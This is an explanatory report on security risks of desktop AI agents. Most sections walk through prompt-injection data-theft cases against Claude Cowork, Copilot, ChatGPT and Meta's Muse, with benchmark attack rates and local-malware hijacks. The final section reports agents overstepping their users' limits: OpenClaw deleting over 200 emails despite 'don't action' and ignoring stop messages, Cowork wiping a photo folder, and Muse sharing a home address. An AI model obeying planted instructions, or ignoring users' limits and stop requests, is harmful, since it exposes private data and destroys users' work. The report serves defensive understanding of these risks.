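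3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of the skill.

Claude read the file, followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest document it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account. The document was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Claude never asked for approval.

PromptArmor used a skill because people often download skills from strangers, but says an ordinary document or web page would have worked too. (A skill can also carry harmful code of its own, which is a separate problem.) The demonstration used no connectors.

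PromptArmor carried out this attack against Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Anthropic's weakest model. In a second test, it used Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. A user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious technical guide, and Claude sent out customer records by the same route. A stronger model therefore did not remove the problem, but PromptArmor does not report how many attempts failed, so the test is weak evidence for The Decoder's statement that Opus 4.5 "remains highly vulnerable".

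Some accounts of the case differ from the original reports. Rehberger found the October flaw in the code-running feature of Claude's chat, but Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* places it in Claude Code. In the attack, the user connected a folder, uploaded the file and asked for an analysis, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* describes it as needing "no interaction beyond opening the file". Anthropic expects people to do all three with Cowork, so the extra steps make the attack only slightly less worrying.

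#### What the safeguards did

The limits on Cowork worked as Anthropic had configured them. Claude read files that the user gave it, ran commands inside a virtual machine and contacted only an approved address. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list of approved addresses was a defence against prompt injection. The list limited where Claude could send data but not whose account would receive it.

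An approval prompt might not have helped much either. It would have shown a technical command that contacted Anthropic, the company whose product the user was running. The only sign of theft was that the account belonged to someone else, and few users would know to look for that.

Anthropic had warned users on its help page to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor notes that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where sensitive files tend to be. PromptArmor agrees with Willison that it is unfair to expect people who don't program to recognise such actions. A user could hardly have spotted white text in a Word file, and the upload appeared only as one of the commands Claude ran.

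Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. An update in progress is weaker evidence of a fix than a retest showing that the attack no longer worked. Meanwhile, Willison records that Anthropic extended Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor's post.

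Researchers at another company, Oasis, also used Anthropic's file storage to get data out of Claude's chat, according to BeyondMachines' *Claudy Day chaining prompt injection and data exfiltration in Claude AI*. Their attack began with a link that opened Claude with a request already typed in. The user couldn't see part of the request, but the model received all of it.

Rehberger and PromptArmor both published demonstrations, and neither reports a real victim. The attack would leave few traces that a user could recognise, so the lack of known victims is only limited reassurance.

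### EchoLeak and other trusted addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents, had a comparable flaw in 2025. Aim Security found it, named it EchoLeak and published it in June. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. The employee did not need to open it, because Copilot could retrieve it later while looking for material to answer an ordinary work question.

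Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put private information into the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information out. Microsoft had restricted which outside addresses could supply images, but the attack passed through a Microsoft service that the restriction allowed. No approval prompt appeared because Copilot had done nothing except answer a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

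EchoLeak required less of the user than the Cowork attack did. The Cowork user chose to upload a file from a stranger, but an employee cannot choose which emails arrive. A desktop agent that searches the whole mailbox is exposed in the same way, and deleting suspicious messages unread protects it only if the user deletes them before the agent searches.

ChatGPT has had a similar weakness. The security company Tenable found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025). ChatGPT treated links to Bing as safe, and an attacker could disguise a malicious link as a Bing advertising link. OpenAI had fixed some of the seven when the report came out.

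Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each approved an address because a reputable company ran it. But large services store files, redirect visitors and load images for anyone, including attackers. A list of approved addresses is still much better than open internet access, because it leaves an attacker with few routes to try. The agent's maker has to check what a stranger can do at each address on the list.

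### Flaws in Claude's connectors for Notes, Messages and calendars

Hidden instructions can do more damage if the connector has a security flaw. The Hacker News describes a technique called PromptJacking, which exploited flaws in the Claude connectors for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The connectors inserted text into commands without checking it properly, so an attacker could write text that ran their own commands on the user's computer.

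Koi Security, which found the flaws, described an attack in which a user asked Claude an everyday question that led it to search the web. Claude read a malicious page among the results, and text from that page reached the faulty connector. Anthropic, which had made all three connectors, fixed them. The attack was a demonstration and had no known victims.

This attack depended on two weaknesses, one of which developers can fix much more fully than the other. The connector had an ordinary programming error, similar to SQL injection, with an established remedy. Once Anthropic corrected it, a fooled model could no longer use it to run commands. But the model could still follow a page's instructions to use the Notes connector as its developers intended, for example to read a note.

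In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported a related problem with calendars. In its demonstration, a user asked Claude to look at recent events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, and Claude carried them out through a second connector that could run commands on the computer. LayerX said the attack needed no further action from the user and that Anthropic had declined to fix the flaw.

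Anyone can send a calendar invitation, so a calendar, like an inbox, is a source of untrusted content. The user's request to "take care of it" was also broad enough to give a model some reason to treat text in an event as a task, and an automatic check for the user's agreement could make the same mistake. Neither connector had to be faulty for this to work. A cautious user could have judged each connector safe on its own without foreseeing what Claude could do with both.

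### Attacks on Muse through web pages

Meta assumed that such attacks would sometimes succeed and designed Muse to limit the damage. Sheasha writes that any agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads". The agent runs in a closed-off part of its virtual machine and does not see the user's real passwords. Besides Sentinel, a separate set of models checks the main model's input and output for signs of injection. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who shows a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

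Researchers have tested these protections heavily. eWEEK reports that by November 2026, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, though only some of these concerned prompt injection. Meta says its checks now detect the original attack, which imitated browser messages, and 100 variations of it. No one outside Meta has confirmed this, and Meta has not published how often the checks flag harmless pages.

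Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* describes an attack in which someone would have had to trick the user into asking Muse to process a link to a malicious page. The user would then have had to select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. After that, the attacker could have reached private emails and files on the user's virtual machine. Meta first rated the flaw at its second-highest severity level, later lowered it by one level, and decided to make its warnings more prominent. Whether that helps depends on how many people read them. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

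#### NebuSec's report

On 20 November 2026, the security company NebuSec published an attack on Muse in which no prompt appeared. It required only that Muse process a malicious web page, for instance to turn it into a PDF. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, explains how the researchers combined three flaws:

- A flaw in the browser that Muse uses to make PDFs let the page run code in the agent's closed-off area.
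- Sentinel classified certain outgoing requests wrongly, so the researchers could send conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and also alter them.
- A flaw in the core of the Linux operating system let them leave the closed-off area and take control of the whole virtual machine, including the stored passwords and Sentinel itself.

The researchers did not get into other users' machines or the underlying server. NebuSec says Meta fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) covered the report.

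Press accounts differ slightly on whether the flaws harmed anyone. Cornelißen writes that, according to NebuSec, no real users were affected, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* found no reports of abuse. The Hacker News describes the work as a laboratory demonstration but adds that NebuSec's report leaves open whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes.

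As Cornelißen emphasises, the first step went through a browser, so even a model that recognised every hidden instruction would not have stopped it. An agent's user is therefore exposed to faults in every program the agent uses to open other people's files, including programs the user may not know are running.

NebuSec says each of Meta's controls worked as designed. That is hard to reconcile with Sentinel's classification error, unless NebuSec means that the controls were in place and running. Meta had said that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, but in this demonstration private conversations reached it without that approval. Cornelißen suggests that a control outside the virtual machine would have been harder to get around, because the researchers could reach Sentinel once they had taken over the machine.

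Altering an agent's memories may cause trouble long after the attack, because the agent draws on them in later tasks. A false memory could, for example, give the wrong bank details for a supplier. Tenable demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT, in which asking for a summary of a malicious website was enough to plant hidden instructions in the user's stored memories, where they remain after the user closes the page.

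### How often do such attacks succeed?

Researchers have built sets of standard tests because single demonstrations are not enough to answer this question. *AgentDojo* (2024) gives agents 97 tasks in simulated mail, banking and travel services, and combines them with attacks into 629 test cases. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Both measures matter because an agent could avoid injection by refusing to read any email, but it would then be useless to the user.

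Desktop agents need tests on a whole computer. *OS-Harm* (2025) has 150 tasks in programs such as a mail client, a browser and a code editor. A third of the tasks contain injected instructions. The rest test whether the agent helps a user who wants to do harm and whether it causes harm by mistake.

*RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines a virtual computer with simulated websites, so that an instruction on a web page can lead to damage in local files. Across its 864 test cases, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator. The agent started on the page containing the injected instruction, so these figures don't account for the chance that it would never have visited that page.

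The difference between the two agents shows that defences can help a great deal, which contradicts The Decoder's claim that nobody has significantly limited the impact of prompt injection. But *RedTeamCUA* also found that agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases and often failed only because they weren't capable enough. Those agents are now old, and newer ones complete far more of what they attempt. As agents become more capable, they will therefore do more damage unless they also become harder to fool.

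The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic itself puts the attack success rate at about 1%, even with its defences in place, which is lower than the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gives results for especially strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts the rate rose to about a third, and with 100 it reached 63%.

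### Why a low rate can still be too high

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to a rate of 1% and to a rate ten times lower.

| Malicious texts the agent reads | Chance of at least one success at 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
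| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 52 (one a week for a year) | 41% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Only an attacker's attempts count here, not the thousands of harmless emails an agent reads. Nobody has published how many malicious texts an ordinary user's agent encounters, so one a week is an assumption, and it may be far too high for most people today. A successful injection also does harm only if the agent has the access the attacker needs and a way to send data out.

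Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, a 5% success rate would rise to about 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured rate for Opus 4.5 rose more slowly, from 5% to 63%, probably because some situations are harder to attack and repeating a similar attempt there adds little. The table therefore probably overstates the risk from many similar attempts on one user, but the measured increase is still large.

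An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also target many people at once. If an attack works 1% of the time, one email to 10,000 users whose agents all read it would succeed about 100 times. This is why Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Spam filters are useful at such rates because a missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds, but a missed injection could expose a folder of bank statements.

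Test averages also count every attempt as if the attacker had sent it to a victim. Rehberger worked on his instructions in private until Claude stopped refusing them. An attacker with a subscription to the same product can do this too, then send the victim's agent only the version that worked. The maker can block that version once it learns of it, as Meta did with the imitated browser messages, but this does not protect the first users who receive it.

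## Can other software on the computer take over the agent?

A malicious program on the same computer can take control of the agent software, which holds the permissions, without having to mislead the agent's model with text in an email. Patrick Wardle, the macOS security expert who questioned Meta's assurances about Muse, found flaws that allowed this in the Mac apps for Muse and ChatGPT. The flaws became public in September 2026. The malicious program had to be running on the Mac already, and there are no known victims.

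### Borrowed permissions

macOS grants permissions to each application separately. A game that someone downloaded yesterday cannot read their Messages history, because they never gave it Full Disk Access. But if the game can get ChatGPT to read the messages for it, macOS sees only a request from ChatGPT, which may well have that permission. Security researchers call a program that others misuse in this way a "confused deputy". It has real authority and exercises it for someone who has none.

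Wardle compares AI agents to a building caretaker, who needs keys to every room to do the job. The French technology site Clubic explains that anyone who hijacks the agent gets access to everything the agent can reach.

The table shows what a malicious program on a Mac could gain from an agent that the user has given the relevant access.

| What the malicious program is after | Without the agent | Through the agent |
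|---|---|---|
| The Messages history | macOS blocks it | Full Disk Access covers it |
| Sending an email from the Mail program | macOS asks the user first | The user has already agreed that the agent may control Mail |
| Clicking and typing in other applications | The user has to turn on a switch in System Settings | The switch is already on |
| Mail in an online account | It needs a password or another credential | The agent's connector has a credential |

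ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin alone requires the first three kinds of access, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Other software gains less access by taking over an agent on Windows, where a classic desktop program can usually open the user's files anyway. The last row still applies there, because an agent may be connected to accounts whose contents are not stored on the computer.

The problem is older than AI agents. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026), a report by the researchers who found the flaw, describes how attackers could misuse Archive Utility, the program that opens compressed files on a Mac. Until macOS 26.4, Archive Utility had access to nearly every file. An attacker could combine this access with a quirk in how the sandbox handles drag and drop to read files belonging to Safari, Messages and Notes, and to hijack applications from other companies. The attacker's program needed no special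 permissions. Mysk confirmed the flaw in macOS 26.0 to 26.3.2 and thinks earlier versions probably have it too.

A general assistant needs much more access than a program that unpacks files, because it has to search mail, messages and documents. Its maker therefore has to ensure that other programs cannot give it commands.

### The flaw in ChatGPT for Mac

ChatGPT's Mac app consists of several components that send requests to one another. Each has a digital signature, which confirms that OpenAI made it and that nobody has changed it since. The components check these signatures so that they don't act on requests from other software.

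Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, Wardle's macOS security organisation, found a gap in these checks. According to the news site Infobae, a component of the app that runs scripts accepted commands from elsewhere and could pass them to the main ChatGPT process. The component's signature was genuine, but a signature only identifies who made a program, not who is sending it commands.

An attacker could use the flaw to read all the conversations the app had stored and to have ChatGPT run commands, such as opening a browser or another sensitive application. According to Clubic, the attacker could also use the user's browser sessions, which may include websites where the user is logged in. The user would not have received an alert, because macOS treated the commands as legitimate instructions from OpenAI's software.

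If someone had used ChatGPT for the invoice task, the stored conversation might contain the supplier's name, the amount and part of the budget. The attacker could read it without access to the mailbox or the spreadsheet.

According to the description of the flaw, a malicious local program could abuse whatever permissions the user had given ChatGPT, so how much further the attacker could have gone depends on those permissions. Wardle's reported demonstration covered conversations and commands, and neither Infobae nor Clubic mentions a test of reading someone's Messages database. Doing so seems plausible on a Mac where ChatGPT had Full Disk Access, but this is an inference from the permissions.

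OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026 that version 26.924.20706 of the app fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-100754 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Wardle considered it extremely easy to exploit and wrote a proof of concept in about a dozen lines of code. OpenAI spokesperson Shane Bauer told WIRED that the company continues to improve its security practices but recognises that it has to move faster.

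Infobae found no confirmed victims in the accounts it consulted and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. However, an attack would be hard to detect afterwards because macOS would treat it as ordinary ChatGPT activity, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it looked for signs of one. Infobae and Clubic both rely on WIRED's reporting, so they count as a single source for the details. OpenAI's own security notice confirms that the flaw existed.

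Some users may not know whether the fix applies to them. OpenAI released a new desktop app in July 2026 and renamed the old one ChatGPT Classic, which people can still use, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes*. The fix's version number suggests that the flaw was in the newer app, but the press reports do not mention whether ChatGPT Classic also had it.

#### What the signatures depend on

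Earlier, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to renew the certificates it uses to sign its Mac software after an attack on the software library Axios, Clubic reports. Anyone who obtained those certificates could sign a malicious program as OpenAI. macOS checks an application's signature when it decides whether a permission applies, so such a program might also inherit the permissions the user had granted to the real ChatGPT. Clubic does not report that this happened.

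Clubic also criticises OpenAI for leaving the ChatGPT app outside the macOS sandbox, which Apple recommends for software that handles private data. A sandbox would limit the damage if someone took over the app, but it would make it much harder for ChatGPT to run commands and operate other programs, which people want a desktop agent to do.

### The flaw in Muse's dictation

Meta released Muse for the Mac on 18 September 2026. Within four days, Wardle published a flaw in its dictation feature, along with code demonstrating the attack. When a user speaks to Muse, the app sends the recording to a server that turns it into text. An undocumented setting determined which server received the recording, and any program running under the user's account could change that setting, as Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) explains.

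An attacker who redirected the dictation could listen to it and add their own instructions. They could also steal the authentication token, which Meta's servers use to check that a request comes from the user. The attack worked only after the user had clicked the microphone button and dictated something.

With the token, the attacker could use Muse as if they were its owner. According to the documentation for Wardle's code, "Muse's access can potentially become the attacker's access." Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* reports that his demonstrations included writing files and taking photos. The malicious program did not need camera permission to take photos because Muse already had it.

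Wardle showed that an attacker who had taken over Muse on a Mac could also send tasks to Muse on a linked iPhone. The attacker could ask for the phone's location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices, and look up contacts, calendars and reminders. They could not send text messages unnoticed, because Muse on the phone only prepared a draft. This is probably because iOS itself makes users confirm messages written by other companies' apps. If so, this iOS rule protected the user even after Muse's own protections had failed.

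Sentinel probably could not have prevented the theft of the recordings, because it checks Muse's actions in Meta's data centre and the recordings were sent from the app on the user's Mac. Sentinel might have stopped some of the attacker's later requests or sent them to the user for approval, but if they arrived with the user's own token, little would have marked them as suspicious.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, that Meta knew of the flaw but had neither commented nor issued a fix. A "zero-day" is a flaw that becomes known before its maker has a fix. Anyone could use Wardle's code in the meantime, which put users at some additional risk but also pressured Meta. Meta then quickly removed the option to change the server's address, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in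 una backdoor*.

Wardle sees two design mistakes behind the flaw. Meta left an undocumented setting where other programs could change it, and sent speech to the cloud even though recent Macs can transcribe it themselves. He considers the second mistake more serious. If the Mac had done the transcription, there would have been no recording to redirect. Meta's fix closes this route, but the speech still goes to a server.

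Wardle has since reported another flaw to OpenAI, involving the connection between ChatGPT and dots. The company was still reviewing it when WIRED published its account. He also announced a talk on security flaws in AI apps for the Mac, to be given in November 2026 at Objective by the Sea, a conference on the security of Apple products. He told WIRED that AI companies are preoccupied with new features, each of which gives attackers something more to try, and that security often comes second.

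### Does it matter if malware is already on the Mac?

In response to the Muse finding, Meta's David Singleton pointed out that the attack is local, so the malicious code must already be on the Mac. The same is true of the ChatGPT flaw. This makes both much less dangerous than an attack that arrives by email and doesn't need malicious code already on the computer. It also supports a common view in software security that once an attacker can run programs on someone's machine, the machine is already compromised and one more flaw changes little.

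That view fits Windows better than the Mac. macOS kept Reece's test program out of the Messages database because the program lacked Full Disk Access. If an agent has that permission, a flaw in the agent can let a malicious program get around that block without showing the user a permission request that might arouse suspicion.

Getting malicious code onto a Mac may also take little effort. Digital Trends reports that Wardle could hijack a Muse account with a variation of ClickFix, a scam that tricks people into running a command themselves. A fake error message might tell them to paste a line of text into Terminal. Without an agent on the Mac, the command might not get far before macOS asked for permission, but with one, that single mistake could expose the accounts and devices the user has connected to the agent.

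Singleton's point is therefore correct, but it does not settle how serious the flaw was, because the extra harm depends on the agent's access. If the user has connected only a folder of invoices, the attacker gains that folder and whatever the agent has stored about earlier tasks. An agent with Full Disk Access and a linked phone gives the attacker far more than malware usually gets by itself, which is why Wardle considers Muse an unusually valuable target. A person who installs several agents also gives malware several programs to try, and a flaw in any one of them may be enough.

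### Conversations and summaries stored on the computer

A malicious program can obtain a user's data without controlling an agent if it can read the agent's files. In July 2024, the software engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito noticed that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing conversations as plain text. He had checked where the app kept its data because he wondered why OpenAI had opted out of the sandbox, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024). He then wrote a small program that displayed the conversations outside ChatGPT. Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, confirmed that it worked on his own computer.

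Pereira Vieito made this public on 2 July, and within two days OpenAI had released an update that encrypts the conversations. To read them before the update, an attacker needed access to the Mac or a program running on it. Fortune (2024) left out this condition, which also limited the later flaws, when it wrote that hackers could have read the conversations "with no effort". INCIBE's *Vulnerabilidad en OpenAI ChatGPT (CVE-2024-40594)* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low severity, at 2.3 out of 10. A single score cannot reflect how much the contents vary between users, for example from recipes to a medical diagnosis.

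Most reports focused on the missing encryption, but Pixel Envy's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac App Stored Conversation History Outside the Sandbox* argues that the location of the files mattered more. Many programs store sensitive data as plain text, but a sandboxed application keeps it in its own folder, which macOS protects from other applications. ChatGPT stored conversations in an unprotected location, so other programs could open them without a permission dialog. According to Fortune, OpenAI offered the app only on its own website, so it did not have to meet Apple's App Store requirements, which would have prevented the problem.

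The argument about location seems right, although encryption does protect the files from a program that copies them but cannot get the key. Encryption does not help when an attacker controls the app, because the app has to decrypt conversations to show them. In the flaw that OpenAI fixed in September 2026, the attacker read the stored conversations through ChatGPT itself.

OpenAI may have repeated part of its 2024 mistake with a newer feature. In August 2026, it added a computer history feature to ChatGPT that is off by default. The feature records what the user clicks and types, and OpenAI's servers condense this into summaries. Clubic, citing Cybersecurity News, reports that the app stores the summaries on the Mac as unencrypted text files, which any program running under the user's account can read. The recordings also stay on the machine for up to 48 hours while the servers process them.

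This is a second-hand report, and it is less well documented than the 2024 flaw, which OpenAI acknowledged and a reporter reproduced. If it is accurate, other programs could get around a macOS protection. A program normally needs the user's permission to monitor the keyboard, but it could open a text file summarizing what the user typed without that permission. The summary might leave out a password or an exact sentence, but it could still reveal that the user had written to a lawyer about a divorce.

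More generally, agents make copies of the data they read. The Messages database is well protected, but when a user asks an agent to summarise a group chat, part of that chat is also stored in the agent's conversation history, and perhaps in a note or document. macOS does not extend the original protection to these copies, so each is only as safe as the place where it is stored. Withdrawing the agent's Full Disk Access later stops further reading, but the copies remain until someone deletes them.

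### Malicious skills and connectors

In the attacks on ChatGPT and Muse, outside software exploited a programming mistake. A malicious skill or connector can work without such a mistake because the user installs it as part of the agent.

A skill can do harm through its instructions, which may tell the model to do something the user would not want, as in PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork. This works only if the model follows them. A skill may also include a script that does the damage itself. The model still has to run the script, but it can do so without knowing what the script does. Outside a sandbox, the script can generally use the agent's macOS permissions.

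Written instructions and scripts need different checks. A user can read a page of instructions, although the author may have hidden some in white text. Few people can judge whether a script is safe, and it may download more code after the user has looked at it. Asking the agent to inspect a skill first is of limited use because the inspection puts the author's text into the model's context.

Connectors can steal data even more easily, since private material passes through them in normal use. In 2025 a mail connector called postmark-mcp sent copies of messages to the connector's author. (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.) Unlike in the demonstrations by security researchers, the connector itself was the malicious product.

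An approval prompt does not protect the user from a connector like this. Suppose the user in the invoice task installs one and then carefully checks the reply to the supplier. The prompt shows the right address, amount and text, so the user approves it. The agent then hands the message to the connector, which sends it to both the supplier and the connector's author. The prompt accurately showed what the agent proposed, but it could not show what the connector would do with the message.

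The model can't detect the theft either, because the connector reports only that the email was sent. Training a model to resist hidden instructions doesn't help, because this attack doesn't use any. A sandbox around the agent may not help much, because a mail connector has to be able to send mail. Someone would have to examine the connector's code or monitor where its messages go, and repeat the check after each update, because an author can add malicious code to a connector that was harmless when installed.

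### OpenClaw installations open to the internet

OpenClaw's users can expose their agent to attackers without installing anything malicious. The agent, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, often runs on a Mac mini. 404 Media reports that fans use it to clean up their inboxes, buy things and manage their calendars, and that they give it instructions through chat services such as Telegram, Signal or Teams. Users can change the agent's settings through a web-based administrative interface.

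Many users have made this page reachable from the internet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, warned that if the interface is also misconfigured, outsiders can read the agent's complete configuration file. The file contains every credential the agent uses, including the keys it uses to access and pay for a language model, the tokens for its chat accounts, and the secrets it uses to access other services on the user's behalf.

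This attack does not need malware, so Singleton's defence of Muse would not apply to it. The attacker can be anywhere and only needs to find the page. With a credential for the user's mail account, they can go directly to the mail service without persuading the agent to do anything. This bypasses the agent's approval prompt, and the mail service may not be able to distinguish the attacker from the agent.

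An internet scan can easily overstate how many people are at risk. It counts the interfaces that respond, including those that are not misconfigured. Some of the machines may be abandoned experiments with no mailbox attached, or decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. A scan can also miss installations that were switched off at the time. O'Reilly's warning applies to installations that are both reachable and misconfigured, a smaller group than a scan would find.

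Running OpenClaw on a separate computer gives only partial protection. It keeps the agent away from the files and Messages database on the user's main machine, but the separate computer still holds the credentials for online accounts, because the agent needs them to work. If someone has read the configuration file, the user has to take the interface off the internet and also replace every credential in the file, since the attacker's copies work until the issuing services stop accepting them.

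## What has gone wrong without an attacker?

Users have reported that, without any attack, desktop agents deleted their data, disclosed information about them, or started work they had not asked for.

| Reported mistake | What the user had allowed | What failed | Could the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails | Suggestions only | The agent lost an instruction during a long task | Unclear |
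| Claude Cowork deleted over 15,000 family photos | Deleting temporary Office files | The approval prompt did not cover what the agent deleted | Yes, through iCloud |
| Muse gave a seller's address to a buyer and arranged a pickup | All replies on Facebook Marketplace | The permission was too broad | No |
| Claude Code's helper agents sent a user's email address to websites | Background tasks such as a brand study | Apparently, no prompt appeared | No |
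| Dots opened browser tabs on a locked Mac | Unclear | Unclear | Tabs are easy to close |

These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often agents fail. News reports would look the same whether agents made five mistakes in a thousand tasks or five in a million. But a single well-documented case can show how a safeguard fails.

### The deleted emails

Summer Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 she was trying out the OpenClaw agent on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she connected it to her main one. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

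OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting. A screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent still running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini. She stopped the agent there by ending all its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It is unclear whether she got the emails back.

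Yue believes that her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction of the earlier conversation, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this as her belief, not as an established cause. Her explanation fits the screenshot, in which the agent was still working on old mail but no longer waiting for permission.

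Compaction less easily explains why the stop messages had no effect, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have held the messages until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and continued. A screenshot of the conversation cannot show which happened.

The evidence for the case is Yue's own posts and screenshots, which the news reports repeat. She knows the subject from her work and had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. Her account of what happened is therefore credible, though her diagnosis of the cause is less certain.

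Yue had typed her rule into the conversation, so it worked only while it remained in the model's context and the model followed it. If the software had required approval for each deletion, compaction could not have removed that requirement. The two can look alike to a user because the agent asks first in both cases, as long as it follows the typed instruction.

The weeks on the test inbox could not have revealed the difference. Suppose an agent sorts a test inbox 100 times without a mistake. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the trial cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. If Yue's explanation is right, her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she would not have seen this fault however many times she repeated the test.

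### The deleted photographs

In early 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked to delete what it identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. It then deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the folder held over 15,000 photos, including wedding pictures.

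Unlike OpenClaw in Yue's case, Cowork asked before deleting something, and Davidov agreed to the removal of temporary files. *Claude Codes #3* by thezvi noted that a January update was supposed to require explicit permission before all deletions, but nothing in the reports suggests that Davidov saw a prompt about photos.

How the agent came to delete them is less clear. NDTV reports that it deleted the wrong folder while cleaning up temporary files. But in a screenshot quoted by Futurism, Claude wrote that it had made a mistake "while reorganizing the photos", because its script ran a delete command on a folder that it took to be separate and empty.

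If NDTV is right, the agent misapplied a permission it had. According to Claude's message, though, a script deleted the folder during a different part of the job, which would make the question about Office files largely irrelevant. The message is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of its own actions. Meta, for example, said that its own product, Muse, had misdescribed how it got a journalist's messages, NDTV Profit reports.

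Under either explanation, the prompt described the files as the agent had classified them. "Temporary Office files" sounds harmless, so the user had little reason to refuse. A prompt that named the folder and gave the number of files in it would have been much harder to approve by mistake. But the software would have to work out what a script will delete before running it, which is difficult when the script selects the files as it runs.

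The agent used the command "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without moving the files to the Trash. It can finish before a person could react, so a stop button probably would not have helped much. Standard recovery tools also failed. Davidov got the photos back with help from Apple Support, using a recovery feature of iCloud Drive.

Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says users can recover files deleted from iCloud Drive within the last 30 days, but not files they have permanently removed. The recovery therefore depended on the folder being in iCloud Drive and on someone noticing in time that the photos were gone, rather than on a safeguard in Cowork.

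Most of the public evidence again comes from the user. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, says that Cowork "allegedly" deleted the folder and attributes the recovery to Davidov's own report. Davidov also supplied the screenshot of Claude's message that supports his account of the deletion.

### The buyer at the door

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. Muse agreed to sell a Logitech keyboard listed at 15 Canadian dollars, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between eight and ten that evening.

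Robb was out and knew nothing about it. According to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb at first said that he had not approved any of this, and TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* reported that Muse had given out his address "without permission". After going through the records with Meta, he added that the agent had offered him one-time or permanent permission to send messages during setup, and he had chosen "Allow Always", as SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains. The permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself.

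The seller had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. David Singleton of Meta said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

Robb and Singleton can both be right. The software sent only messages that the permission allowed, but one click had covered several quite different decisions:

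- answering questions about the keyboard
- giving a stranger Robb's home address
- accepting a price
- agreeing on a time for the stranger to come
- stating that Robb was at home

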